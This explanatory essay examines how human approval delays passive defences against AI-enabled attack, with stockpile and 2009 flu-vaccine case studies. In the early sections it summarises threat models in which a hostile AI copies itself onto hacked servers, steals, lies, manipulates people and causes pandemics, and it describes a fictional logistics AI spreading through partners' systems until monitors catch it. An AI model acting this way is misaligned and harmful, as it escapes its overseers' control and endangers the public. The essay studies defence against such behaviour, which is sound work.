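# Human decisions inside passive defences against AI-enabled attack

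## What passive defence promises and where a decision remains

A passive defence is a protection put in place before an attack and meant to work without a fast response by the defender. Examples include air filters in public buildings and warehouses of antibiotics. Most such measures are older than modern artificial intelligence, but they have drawn new interest because an AI system, either misused by criminals or outside its owners' control, might carry out an attack faster than human institutions can respond. A protection already in place when the attack begins seems to free the defender from having to act as fast as the attacker.

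Many passive defences still depend on someone acting. An official has to release antibiotics, a health ministry has to order a vaccine, a grid operator has to disconnect the part of the network that intruders have reached, or an administrator has to install a security patch. Each of these is a live decision, meaning a choice someone must make after an attack begins and before the defence can take effect. The dispute is over how much harm the delay does, and whether taking people out of the decision would save enough time to matter.

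### The argument from unequal constraints

The obvious alternative to building protections in advance is to let a friendly AI fight a hostile one. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, doubt that the fight would be even. Writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, they imagine two systems each capable of taking over the world, one hostile and the other doing what its human owners intend. The law holds those owners, whether people or companies, liable for what their system does, so the defending AI in effect has to stay within the law. The attacker can copy itself onto any server it hacks, hire helpers with stolen money, manipulate people, and gather resources "without waiting for humanity to consent".

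The argument is mainly about what each side is allowed to do, but it also bears on speed, because permission takes time to get. On this account, an AI acting as a police force could act only after the attacker had broken a law, and only inside its own state's territory. An AI working for a security company would have few legal options beyond its client's own servers.

Otto and SammyDMartin think it would be hard for the law to give defenders more room. If a defending AI broke the rules, the public backlash would grow with the system's power, and they can imagine a backlash so large that the AI would have to take over the world just to keep operating slightly outside the law. Legislators could write more permissive rules instead, but those rules might threaten citizens or make their lives worse, and would probably not pass while the public does not understand the danger.

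They conclude that the attacker wins only where its freedom outweighs the money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities that a law-abiding defender may have. They rate biology as strongly favouring the attacker and computer security as moderately favouring it, but call these ratings speculative. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* similarly acknowledges that many AI alignment projects seem to rely on defence having the advantage, and that little work has gone into finding out whether it does.

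Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had made the core of this argument in early 2022, in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*. To the objection that good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems whose abilities are at least roughly as broad as a human's) could stop the bad ones, he replied that there might be no good ones at first if nobody has worked out how to control an AGI's motives. An out-of-control AGI would also have advantages that a good one lacks. It could steal, lie, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and it would not have to coordinate people with different beliefs and goals. Byrnes returned to the subject that October in the post "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?", which Otto and SammyDMartin list among their references.

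The point about coordination bears most directly on delay, because even a defender with full legal authority would lose time while the people responsible for it reached agreement. Neither Byrnes nor the later post estimates how much time this would take.

### The reply: build the defence first

One answer to fast AI-enabled attacks is to stop trying to match their speed. Marcus Hutchins, who halted the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, makes this case for computer networks in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). He points out that attacks too fast for any human response are not new. In 2003, without AI, the number of machines infected with the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. Hutchins thinks companies rely too much on their security operations centre, the team that watches for alarms, and do too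 little to make the network hard to move through. Intruders often get control of a company's whole network because technicians log in to ordinary office computers with powerful accounts, which leaves a reusable form of the password in memory. Keeping those accounts off ordinary machines closes that route however fast the intruder moves.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues along the same lines about disease in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI kills nearly everyone with a dozen engineered pathogens. Buterin replies that air filtering, ventilation and UVC (short-wave ultraviolet light that destroys microbes) cut airborne transmission passively. He wants more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". One of his reasons, separate from speed,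 is that a powerful AI could subvert a centrally commanded defence and turn it into a weapon, but thousands of separate filters have no command centre to seize. He also thinks incomplete protection can be useful, since a high chance that an attack would even partly fail might deter an AI from attacking at all.

### The rejoinder: somebody still has to decide

Buterin's estimate of what his measures can achieve depends partly on people deciding to quarantine. He estimates that together they would cut R0, the average number of people each case infects in a population with no immunity, by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20. Cleaner air contributes a factor of 4, telling infected people at once that they need to quarantine contributes 3, and a modest boost to the immune system of the airways contributes 1.5, for a product of 18. If people don't stay at home after a warning, the factor of 3 is lost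 and the product is 6. Measles usually has an R0 of 12 to 18, so dividing it by 18 would bring each case down to one new infection or fewer, and the disease would stop spreading. Dividing it by 6 would leave two or three new infections per case, and the disease would keep spreading.

No single text seems to state this rejoinder in full, and its parts come from people arguing about other things. Schneier on Security's *The Speed of Security* argues that someone has to notice an attack, because firewalls and similar products are essentially sensors and "monitoring requires people". The clearest description of the need for someone to decide is on MalwareTech, where Hutchins traces a typical company's response from alert through triage, a declared incident and a review to clean-up, and says that it can take days. The team that spots the intruder often has no power to remove the intruder, because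 other departments want to deliberate first. In many cases, he writes, the ransomware goes off during that delay.

Otto and SammyDMartin also describe a fictional logistics AI that has begun to spread itself through its partners' systems. Monitoring software flags it and alerts a crisis centre. AI tools there draft a containment plan, and human operators carry it out before the AI can entrench itself. The defence works because the operators act quickly enough, but Otto and SammyDMartin don't remark on this or say how long any step takes.

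### The condition for success

Putting times on it takes four quantities. Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the moment a defender recognises it. Decision delay runs from that recognition to an authorised order to act, and action delay from the order to the moment the defence takes effect. The damage window is the time from the start of the attack until the harm can no longer be prevented. The defence succeeds if

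detection delay + decision delay + action delay < damage window.

The idea has a precedent in computer security. Winn Schwartau described a similar inequality, which he called time-based security, in the journal article *Time-based security explained* (1998). In a later magazine piece he writes it as P > D + R, where P is how long a protection holds, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to react. Banks already buy vaults according to how long the wall resists a torch. For a network, Schwartau allows ten seconds to detect an intruder, two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to get to where they can act, and two to fix the problem, for a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Since nobody can say how long a network's protections would hold, he advises setting P to zero and asking how much damage an intruder could do in the time it takes to detect and react.

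Schwartau's nine minutes include no time for asking permission. He wants managers to agree beforehand which reaction follows which kind of alarm, so that the administrator acts first and telephones them afterwards. He says he has seen companies come to a near standstill during an attack because they had no such policy. Measuring decision delay separately from action delay shows how much time that agreement saves.

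The damage window also differs somewhat from P. A vault's protection ends when the burglar gets in, but harm can still be prevented after an attack has reached its target. For example, antibiotics can save people who have already inhaled anthrax spores. The window may also close at different times for different victims, so a defence that arrives too late for some can still protect others.

### What human approval adds

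Much of the decision delay may be spent on work that any decision-maker would need, such as waiting for a laboratory to confirm a result, so the whole delay should not be counted as time added by human oversight. Approvals also occur at other stages. A technician may need permission to run the test that reveals the attack, and a local authority may have to sign off after the national order has gone out.

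Oversight latency is therefore the time from the start of the attack until the defence works, minus what that time would have been if every required human approval had come instantly and nothing else had changed.

The last condition matters when work continues during the wait. Suppose an approval takes *a* hours and loading the trucks takes *p* hours. If loading starts only after the approval arrives, the total is *a* + *p* hours, and an instant approval would save *a* hours. If loading starts when the approval is requested, the total is the longer of *a* and *p*. An instant approval would then save *a* − *p* hours, or nothing if *a* is less than *p*, because loading would still take *p* hours and would now count as action delay instead of decision delay. The measured decision time would be *a* hours in both cases.

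In an invented example, an intruder alters the chemical dosing at a town's waterworks, and the tainted water takes ten hours to reach the first houses. The town has a sealed reserve tank. Before the town can switch to it, a public health officer must approve the switch, which takes five hours, and a crew must drive two hours to a valve station and spend one hour turning the valves. At first, the crew leaves only after the officer approves.

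| Invented case | Detection | Approval | Travel and valves | Total | Total with instant approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm after 3 hours | 3 h | 5 h | 3 h | 11 h | 6 h |
| Alarm after 8 hours | 8 h | 5 h | 3 h | 16 h | 11 h |

Oversight latency is five hours in both cases. With the early alarm, the tainted water arrives after ten hours, so instant approval protects the town by cutting the response from eleven hours to six. With the late alarm, the water arrives before the switch is complete whatever the officer does, and only faster detection or a quicker crew would help. In the early case, the officer can also stay in charge if the crew drives out during the deliberation. The switch is then complete after nine hours, and oversight latency falls to three. It would fall to zero if the officer needed only two hours to decide.

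Approval therefore decides the outcome only when the total exceeds the damage window by no more than the oversight latency. Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, describes a case from real networks that resembles the late alarm. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. Hutchins points out that if the clean-up takes 30 minutes, a human attacker is still faster than the defence, even if an AI triages the alerts in milliseconds. The 30-minute figure is his assumption, and he does not say how much of that time would be spent waiting for approval.

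### Three kinds of defence

Reactor designers once used the word "passive" in conflicting ways, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to settle its meaning in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The agency calls a safety system passive if it supplies for itself the signal to switch from its normal state to its safe one, the force to make the change, and the means of continuing afterwards. It grades passivity from A to D. A wall that holds in radiation is in category A, and cooling by natural circulation of air or water is in category B. Category C adds moving parts, such as a relief valve that the pressure itself pushes open. In category D, an outside signal, powered by a battery for instance, may start the process, which then runs passively, but the agency rules out starting it by hand.

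Defences against AI-enabled attack divide similarly into those that work without intervention, those that act on a trigger and those that need an order. An air filter works without intervention and has no detection, decision or action delay, so the main question is how much harm it stops. A trigger is a preset condition that starts a defensive action when met, as when security software quarantines a computer that behaves suspiciously. Triggered defences have detection and action delays but no decision delay, because someone made the decision when they set the condition. A stockpile needs an order before it is used, so it has all three delays. It would not count as passive under the IAEA's standard.

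A measure can change kind over its life, as when a software patch needs an order to be installed but then works without further action. Defences of different kinds can also help each other. The IAEA uses the term "grace period" for the time during which a safety function is assured without any action by staff. Filters that slow an epidemic provide something similar, because they lengthen the damage window for a vaccine that still needs an order.

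The agency warns that passive devices are not necessarily reliable and remain open to mechanical failure and deliberate interference. It adds that active systems allow much more precise control, which an operator may want during an accident.

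## Releasing a medical stockpile

Governments buy emergency medicines years ahead, but the medicines protect nobody until someone orders their release. The US Strategic National Stockpile, which Congress founded in 1999, is a federal reserve of antibiotics, vaccines, antidotes and equipment in warehouses at undisclosed locations. Excluding COVID-19, about three-quarters of its spending on supplies from 2015 to 2021 was for smallpox and anthrax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023).

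Federal planners also use an anthrax attack as a scenario for preparing cities. The bacteria form spores, and someone who inhales them usually stays well for days before falling ill. Antibiotics do not work on the spores, but they kill the bacteria that emerge from them, so a person who starts taking pills during this incubation period can escape the disease. Because inhaled anthrax does not spread from person to person, the damage window depends on how long the bacteria take to make people ill, and health officials can estimate it roughly.

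### Who decides at each step

Suppose someone releases anthrax spores over an American city. The table shows the steps from the first warning to a patient receiving antibiotics. Its times come from the Institute of Medicine's *Prepositioning Antibiotics for Anthrax* (2012) and the *Division of Strategic National Stockpile (DSNS) Program Review* (2012), a study by outside experts for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The experts estimated the local times themselves.

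| Step | Who decides or acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Laboratories or doctors find anthrax; health officials judge the risk | 10–34 h by air sampler, often days by patients |
| Request | State or local health officials, through the governor's office | No figure |
| Release | The federal health secretary | No figure |
| Delivery to the state | Stockpile staff and carriers | Up to 12 h for the first packages, 12–24 h for the bulk |
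| Sorting | State staff at a receiving warehouse | 1–4 h |
| Opening dispensing sites | State and local health departments | 2–12 h after the state's decision, or 1–3 h after the medicine arrives, whichever is later |
| Taking the drug | Officials issue the instruction; each person decides | No figure |

Neither work estimates how long the request or the release takes, the two steps at which officials approve something. The Institute of Medicine called the time to a decision difficult to predict and did not study it closely, because its task was to advise on where to store antibiotics. But it warned that doubts about the evidence, political considerations and dealings between agencies could delay the decision.

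The doubts are reasonable. BioWatch, a federal network of air samplers, detects genetic material from the bacteria. A positive result does not show that the spores are alive or that anyone has inhaled them. Officials may want to know how many samplers tested positive, whether people or animals are sick, and what the police and intelligence services have heard.

If state officials decide they need help, they work with a federal regional coordinator and send a request to the operations centre of the Department of Health and Human Services. Federal staff assess how much of the request they can fill. The department's secretary has discretion over the release and does not have to declare a public health emergency first. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Strategic National Stockpile*, Susan Sherman, a lawyer for the department, called the belief that a declaration is necessary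 a common misconception. Sherman said the Secretary of Homeland Security can also require a deployment.

The CDC ran the stockpile until 2018, when operational control passed to another part of the health department, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). Older accounts therefore still name the CDC. Domestic Preparedness argued that the move makes decisions about when to deploy the stockpile more efficient, because ASPR also coordinates federal medical responses, but it gave no timings. A 2025 reorganisation plan would have put ASPR under the CDC. A federal judge halted key parts of the plan, and ASPR was still separate in January 2026, according to the blog post *Read the plan* (2026). ASPR's budget request that April still included the stockpile (ASPR, 2026).

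Distributing the drugs may require another approval after the release. Federal law normally requires a prescription and an individual label for these antibiotics, so officials may need an emergency use authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hand them out to a whole city. When the Institute of Medicine wrote, the FDA could issue one only after the health secretary had declared an emergency. In 2013 Congress widened the FDA's powers to cover products still held in reserve, which Sherman said made deployment easier.

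The patient makes the last decision, and faster approval would not help someone who has the pills at home but hesitates to take them. In a Harvard poll described by the Institute of Medicine, 89 per cent of respondents said that after an attack on their town they would fetch antibiotics within 48 hours if officials told them to. Of those, 34 per cent would probably wait to take the pills until they knew they had been exposed. People behaved similarly after the anthrax letters of 2001. Interviewers followed up more than 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 people whom officials had advised to take antibiotics for at least 60 days. Nearly all had obtained their first supply, but 10 per cent had never started it, and only 44 per cent of those who obtained the drug finished the course.

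### Where the 12 hours begin

The stockpile is best known for its promise to deliver within 12 hours. The promise covers its push packages, which are ready-packed containers with a broad mix of supplies for an unidentified threat. They make up less than 5 per cent of the stock. The 12 hours run from the federal government's decision to deploy until the containers reach the state's receiving warehouse, so they exclude all detection and decision delay and the later part of action delay.

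According to the CDC review, the 12-hour figure came from what logistics experts judged achievable, not from the biology of anthrax. Planners then chose warehouse sites to meet it. The review is inconsistent about when the 12 hours start. Its description of the push packages counts from the federal decision, but the first question put to its experts assumed that a city could start sending medicine to dispensing sites 12 hours after *requesting* it. Both can be true only if the 12 hours include federal approval, the journey and local sorting.

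Whether federal deliberation delays treatment depends on what the state does in the meantime. Local staff can set up dispensing sites while they wait for the federal decision. At the top of the review's range, this takes 12 hours from the state's decision. If the medicine takes 12 hours to arrive after the federal decision, plus an hour to sort and an hour to put out, the sites will be ready before it arrives, and each hour of federal deliberation will delay the first dose by an hour.

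Quicker delivery changes the result. The Institute of Medicine reports estimates that the first shipment would reach the cities at highest risk in four to eight hours. If delivery took four hours and approval were instant, the pills would be ready after six hours, ignoring the drive between sites, but nobody could hand them out until the sites opened at hour 12. Federal officials could therefore deliberate for six hours without adding any oversight latency.

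### Two ways to count 48 hours

A second target covers the whole local effort. The Cities Readiness Initiative, a CDC programme for 72 metropolitan areas, aims to give antibiotics within 48 hours to everyone who may have been exposed. The Institute of Medicine counts the 48 hours from the decision to dispense. In *A Model for the Rapid Distribution of Critical Medical Countermeasures* (2015), the industrial engineer Roger Fiske counts from the decision to activate the delivery system, and requires that the last person in need at the last open site be treated within that time. The CDC review gives no starting point, so its 48 hours could also be read as starting at exposure.

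Even "the decision" is ambiguous, because a state may decide to dispense before the federal government decides to release anything. The 48 hours include federal deliberation only if the count starts with the state's decision rather than the federal one.

The table below works through three anthrax attacks, assuming that officials take 12 hours to decide after recognising the attack and that delivery and dispensing then take 48 hours. The last column uses a limit of 96 hours from exposure, the Institute of Medicine's estimate of the shortest likely incubation period.

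| How the attack comes to light | Recognised | Decision | Last dose | Within 48 h of decision | Within 48 h of exposure | Within 96 h of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sampler result | 10 h | 22 h | 70 h | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slow sampler result | 34 h | 46 h | 94 h | Yes | No | Yes |
| First patient with inhaled anthrax | 96 h | 108 h | 156 h | Yes | No | No |

If the clock starts at the decision, all three responses meet the target, including the one in which people have been falling ill for two and a half days before the last dose. A government could take a week to decide and still meet it. If the clock starts at exposure, the target covers every delay, but the first two responses miss it even though everyone gets the drug before the first symptoms are likely. The target would also be impossible to meet after a slow sampler result, because the 12-hour decision would leave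 two hours to supply a city. Neither version measures whether people take the pills.

Under the 96-hour limit, officials have 14 hours to decide whether to approve the release after the slow sampler result and 38 hours after the quick one. If they take longer, the last dose will come too late.

The evidence for the 96-hour figure is thin. Most of it comes from the 2001 letters and a 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where spores probably escaped from a military facility. A few Sverdlovsk patients reportedly fell ill after two or three days, but no laboratory work confirmed that they had inhaled anthrax. Planning documents often use two days, a figure that the Institute of Medicine traces partly to human experiments with other diseases.

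### What an hour of waiting costs

To estimate how many people a late response would still save, the Institute of Medicine fitted a simple curve to the Sverdlovsk data. If treatment starts *t* hours after exposure, the share of victims it can save is about

1 − (0.004*t*)².

Let *d* be the hours from exposure to the decision, and *g* the hours from the decision to the last dose. If people receive their pills at a steady rate throughout *g*, averaging the curve over that period gives the share saved:

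*S* = 1 − 0.000016 × (*d*² + *dg* + *g*²/3).

The Institute of Medicine compared three places to keep the antibiotics and four times for the decision. In its example, a sampler result arrives at 24 hours, a doctor diagnoses the first patient at 48, and a laboratory confirms the diagnosis at 60. The fourth time, 120 hours, is for a case in which detection and diagnosis both come late.

| Where the antibiotics are | Time to last dose | Decision at 24 h | At 48 h | At 60 h | At 120 h |
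|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central stockpile | 48 h | 96% | 91% | 88% | 67% |
| Local caches | 12 h | 99% | 95% | 93% | 75% |
| Homes | 0 h | 99% | 96% | 94% | 77% |

With a central stockpile, officials who act on the sampler's result save about five more people in every hundred than officials who wait a day for a patient to appear. That day is decision delay, but much of it may not be oversight latency, because the officials are waiting for evidence and an automated decision-maker would face the same uncertain result.

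Delaying the decision by an hour also causes more deaths than making dispensing take an hour longer. If the decision comes at hour 48 and dispensing takes 48 hours, the formula gives about 230 additional deaths per 100,000 exposed people for one more hour of waiting, and about 130 for one more hour of dispensing. This is because waiting delays everyone equally, while slower dispensing hardly affects the people at the front of the queue. A separate model by Hupert and colleagues, which the Institute of Medicine summarises, also finds a late start more harmful than a slow finish. Each further day before treatment starts adds 5.2 to 6.5 per cent more hospitalisations among the exposed, and each further day needed to finish adds 2.4 to 2.9 per cent.

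These figures are rough. The Institute of Medicine offers its model for insight, not as the sole basis for decisions. The 67 per cent figure also comes from applying the formula beyond its intended limit of 150 hours. The exponential curve behind the formula fits the data for longer and gives about 72 per cent.

### How real releases have gone

The first real deployments followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn. Greg Burel, a director of the stockpile, told the National Academies workshop that both deployments used push packages and support staff. But fast delivery could not help people whose exposure nobody had noticed.

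At the Brentwood postal facility in Washington, two contaminated letters went through the sorting machines on 12 October. Four workers fell ill on 16 October. More than 2,000 others received no antibiotics until 21 October, because officials had not recognised the risk to them. Even a delivery that took the full 12 hours would be a small part of that nine-day delay. The delay was 11 days at a postal facility in New Jersey and 13 to 19 days at an office building in Florida.

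None of the people who started antibiotics this late is known to have developed inhaled anthrax. This may mean that the damage window is long, or that few of them would have fallen ill even without treatment. One analysis cited by the Institute of Medicine estimated that antibiotics prevented fewer than 50 cases across the three sites. The 2001 campaign also reached only about 10,000 people, so it is a poor guide to how long treating a city would take.

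For its review, CDC asked six experts, who met in 2009, whether delivery from central warehouses was fast enough for a city attacked with anthrax. It also asked whether placing stock closer, so that cities could use it after three, six or nine hours, would help. The experts could not answer because the data did not exist. For example, nobody knew whether dispensing sites would be ready before the medicine reached them. The experts thought dispensing was the weak link, since it needs the most people and is impossible to test in full, and they asked for a simple model of the whole chain. The agency's scientific advisers approved the findings in September 2011.

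If they were right, a quicker federal decision would deliver the first dose sooner but would not much help a city that cannot staff its dispensing sites. The Institute of Medicine reached a similar view of dispensing. It also knew of no large exercise of the vendor-managed stock, which would have to supply most of the medicine after the push packages ran out. Burel later said that no response in the stockpile's history had matched the plans made for it.

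Delays in recent releases are no easier to measure. ASPR's *Stand Ready. Move Fast. Save Lives* (2025) lists that year's deployments, including mpox treatments, antiviral drugs for H5N1 bird flu and a temporary medical station for floods in Washington State. It gives no dates for the requests, approvals or arrivals, so an outsider cannot calculate how much of the wait was for permission.

### Keeping antibiotics closer to patients

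Storing the medicine near the people who will need it also saves time. The Institute of Medicine compared local warehouses, caches in hospitals, pharmacies and workplaces, and kits in people's homes.

Storing medicines locally does not necessarily give local officials the authority to release them. The federal government has placed containers of nerve-agent antidote in more than 1,340 locations, but when the Institute of Medicine wrote, the CDC kept control of the contents until their release. A state or hospital that owns its stock does not have to request it from the federal government, wait for a federal decision, or wait for it to travel a long distance. Health officials must still decide that an attack has happened, and staff must still hand out the pills. People who keep a kit at home do not need a dispensing site either, but someone must still recognise the attack and tell them when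 to take the pills, and they must then choose to take them.

Most of the estimated benefit comes from the caches. If the decision comes at hour 48, they raise the share saved from 91 to 95 per cent, and home kits add only one more percentage point. But this assumes that caches let everyone receive a dose within 12 hours. In a study of Minneapolis-St Paul for the Institute of Medicine, caches that served a fifth of the population cut the total dispensing time only from about 48 hours to 43, which by the formula above raises the share saved by about 0.6 of a percentage point. Home kits would not be quite instant either, since some people would be out or would not hear the news for several hours.

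The same study estimated costs for 1.7 million people. Each type of cache would cost about $720,000 to set up. Hospitals and pharmacies could use up their stock before it expired, so replacing it would cost almost nothing. Workplaces would need about $726,000 a year for new stock and $3.7 million a year to train staff. Kits for every home would cost $16.5 million at first and $14.2 million a year to replace. Safe disposal, at roughly $3 a kit, would add about $5 million each time. Kits designed and approved for sale to the public would cost more.

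Misuse is another objection to home kits. People often take prescription antibiotics wrongly, and the Institute of Medicine expected them to misuse antibiotics kept at home too. Taking the drugs for other illnesses can cause side effects, encourage resistant bacteria and leave the kit empty when an attack comes. A central stockpile can also supply a different drug if the attackers use a resistant strain, which a kit with one antibiotic cannot do.

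The Institute of Medicine advised against home storage for the general public and prioritised better dispensing and local stocks. It made exceptions for some housebound patients and emergency workers. In a Minneapolis-St Paul trial, postal workers who had volunteered to deliver antibiotics after an attack kept kits at home and at work so they could protect themselves and start their rounds. Planners calculated that 179 carriers could reach 205,000 homes in eight to nine hours. But each carrier would need a police escort, and police departments elsewhere doubted they could spare the officers.

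Federal policy has since moved towards local stocks. In 2025 the stockpile began a national effort to help states, localities, tribes and territories build their own reserves, according to ASPR. A state that owns enough antibiotics can start dispensing them without waiting for a federal decision, but its officials must still judge whether a positive air sample justifies giving them to a city's residents.

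## Ordering vaccine production

A government can store antibiotics before an attack because it knows roughly which bacteria they have to kill. A vaccine has to match its target much more closely, so nobody can stockpile a reliable one for a virus that has not appeared yet. Before 2009, many governments had bought vaccine against H5N1 bird flu. The pandemic that year came from an H1N1 virus, and the H5N1 stocks stayed in storage (Rockman, Laurie and Barr, 2020, *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*).

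Governments can prepare to make a vaccine quickly by maintaining factories, a year-round supply of hens' eggs and contracts with manufacturers, but production doesn't begin until someone orders it. The best-documented orders of this kind are for influenza vaccines. An engineered virus would require the same kind of decision if its vaccine had to come from factories that were already busy.

### One factory, two vaccines

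Factories reserved for pandemics would mostly stand idle. Clement Lewin of the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur called them prohibitively expensive at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks* (2019). Pandemic vaccine therefore comes from the factories that make seasonal vaccine, and each factory can make only one of the two at a time. A company with several factories can divide them between the two vaccines, but the industry cannot make huge quantities of both.

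Switching a factory to pandemic vaccine means giving up seasonal vaccine. Seasonal influenza kills up to 500,000 people a year (Cheng, 2009, *WHO meets on production of swine flu vaccine*, Associated Press). The factory cannot change back halfway if officials were wrong to switch. Bruce Gellin of the Sabin Vaccine Institute told the National Academies workshop that officials have to choose when they know very little about the new virus but are certain that switching will reduce the next season's supply.

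Manufacturers may also have contracts to deliver seasonal vaccine, and countries may want different vaccines at the same time, because the old viruses can still cause severe epidemics in places the new one has not reached. *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019* points out that published production timetables assume the factory is not in the middle of a seasonal campaign.

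### From virus to injection

Most influenza vaccine still grows in eggs. The process has seven steps, some of which overlap.

1. Laboratories in the surveillance network of the World Health Organization (WHO) isolate the new virus and choose a strain for the vaccine.
2. Specialist laboratories turn that strain into a seed virus. They usually cross it with a laboratory strain that grows well in eggs, which takes about 21 days. Building the seed virus from synthetic DNA takes about seven. They then check, partly by infecting ferrets, that it is weak enough for factory staff to handle.
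3. Someone orders production, and a factory that is making seasonal vaccine stops.
4. The factory grows the virus while other laboratories prepare a test of the vaccine's strength. The test needs serum from specially injected sheep and takes two to three months to set up. Trials in volunteers show how large a dose people need, and whether they need two.
5. A regulator licenses the vaccine. In 2009 the FDA treated the pandemic vaccine as a change of strain in products it had already licensed, a route that requires no new clinical data.
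6. Factories fill vials and syringes. Lewin put US filling capacity at about 150 million doses, when a pandemic might require 600 million.
7. Health workers give the injections, and protection takes about two weeks to develop.

The order to produce is the third step, so an early order is of little use if the seed virus is not ready.

### The 2009 pandemic

Laboratories first detected the new H1N1 virus on 15 April 2009. On 25 April WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, then its highest formal alarm under international law. By then some manufacturers had made about 60 per cent of their seasonal vaccine for the northern hemisphere.

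On 6 May Marie-Paule Kieny, WHO's head of vaccine research, announced that experts would meet on 14 May to consider whether to recommend large-scale production. She said the answer would depend on how many people the virus was likely to infect and how ill it made them. Even if they recommended it, she said, "the decision will be the manufacturers' to take" (CIDRAP News, 2009). David Fedson, a vaccines expert, told Cheng on the day of the meeting that the outcome was "a foregone conclusion", because without a vaccine the world would have nothing if the virus came back in a worse form.

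The experts gave their advice to WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan. But according to Rockman and colleagues, two of whom worked for the vaccine maker Seqirus, WHO's declaration of a pandemic on 11 June was the signal companies needed to switch.

That declaration caused a long dispute. WHO ranked the threat on a scale of six phases, and Phase 6, a pandemic, required community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions. The scale measured how far the virus had spread, not how dangerous it was. For years, a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but WHO removed those words on 4 May without announcing the change. Britain, France, the United States and other rich countries had signed contracts guaranteeing them pandemic vaccine, and Phase 6 would activate some of the industry's advance-purchase agreements. When the illness proved mild for most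 people, critics accused WHO of changing the definition and hurrying the declaration to enrich manufacturers.

An outside committee examined the charge and reported its findings in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). It found no evidence of commercial influence and concluded that WHO had waited to make the declaration until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. But it criticised WHO for allowing confusion about the definition, keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and dealing too slowly with their possible conflicts of interest.

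If the committee was right, the contracts tied to Phase 6 delayed some orders until WHO was sure about spread. A government buying vaccine would also want to know how severe the disease was. The committee found that severity remained very uncertain well after countries needed to place their orders, so waiting a few more weeks would not have settled the question. The early figures were alarming. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico by 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. As late as August, a US presidential advisory council published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, and the upper part of that range was about five times the later estimate.

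The first American doses arrived in October, near the peak of the main wave. Jacqueline Katz of the CDC told the National Academies workshop that this was largely too late to protect people. Most of the supply came even later.

### How much of the delay was deliberation

| Date in 2009 | Event | Days since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Laboratories detect the virus | 0 |
| 25 April | WHO declares an international emergency | 10 |
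| 14 May | Experts discuss whether to recommend production | 29 |
| 27 May | First candidate seed viruses are ready by this date | 42 |
| 11 June | WHO declares a pandemic | 57 |
| 15 September | The FDA licenses the first vaccines | 153 |
| 5 October | First vaccinations in the United States | 173 |

The 47 days between the two declarations make up more than a quarter of the 173-day total, but laboratories spent most of that time preparing the seed virus, which factories needed before they could start production. If WHO had declared a pandemic as soon as the seed virus was ready, production could have begun at most about 15 days sooner. That possible saving is the oversight latency of the switch, and it is less than a tenth of the total. The 116 days after the declaration went mainly on growing the virus, testing and licensing the vaccine, and filling vials.

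Fifteen days is probably too high for some buyers. By the start of June the US government had decided to spend $800 million on the vaccine, including $650 million to scale up commercial production, so it was not waiting for Phase 6. Kieny had also forecast on 6 May that most manufacturers would need five to six months from the identification of the virus to produce vaccine in quantity, which meant mid-September to mid-October. The first doses came within that period.

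Even so, an order two weeks earlier might have brought every batch forward by two weeks, when the virus was close to its peak. But factories that had not finished making seasonal vaccine would have produced less of it.

Other official decisions added time after the switch. Rockman and colleagues write that the requirement to run trials in adults and children delayed large quantities of vaccine until November or later. Only part of that delay could count as oversight latency, because the trials produced information that an instant approval could not have. Health officials had feared that everyone would need two injections, but the trials showed that one was generally enough, so the same supply could protect twice as many people. H5N1 vaccines without an added booster ingredient had needed six times the standard seasonal dose, so a dose guessed from them would have been far too high.

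A 2006 federal plan aimed for enough vaccine for the whole US population within six months of a pandemic declaration. Participants at an earlier National Academies workshop noted that production in 2009 had kept to the desired schedule. Like the stockpile's 12-hour delivery promise, the six-month target counted time only from an official decision, so it left out the first eight weeks, before the declaration.

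### Who should order the switch

In 2009 WHO described the switch from seasonal to pandemic vaccine production as the manufacturers' decision, while manufacturers looked to WHO for a signal. WHO held three consultations to resolve this. The first, in 2015, worked through scenarios that varied the spread of the virus, its severity and the progress of seasonal production, according to the plan in WHO's *Informal Consultation on Influenza Vaccine Response during the Start of a Pandemic* (2015). The second, in 2016, covered the principles that should guide a switch and the data it would require, according to WHO's *Influenza vaccine response during the start of a pandemic* (2017).

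The results went into WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017), which makes WHO responsible for choosing the vaccine strain and deciding when to switch. WHO is to consult its vaccine advisory group, its surveillance laboratories and, if one is meeting, the emergency committee. It can speed up the preparation of seed viruses once it has credible evidence that a new virus can keep spreading between people. It can then recommend production at any stage on the basis of a risk assessment, so the vaccine order no longer depends on the pandemic declaration that caused so much trouble in 2009. However, WHO cannot compel a company to follow its recommendation.

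The consultations made less progress on what evidence should be enough. *Seasonal vaccines* (Zhang, Hirve and Kieny, 2017) said that the decision process would not be fully operational until someone had identified the data it needed and solved the production bottlenecks. The third consultation, in June 2017, proposed basing the criteria on risk assessment but left WHO working groups to write them, according to the summary reproduced by FluTrackers (2019).

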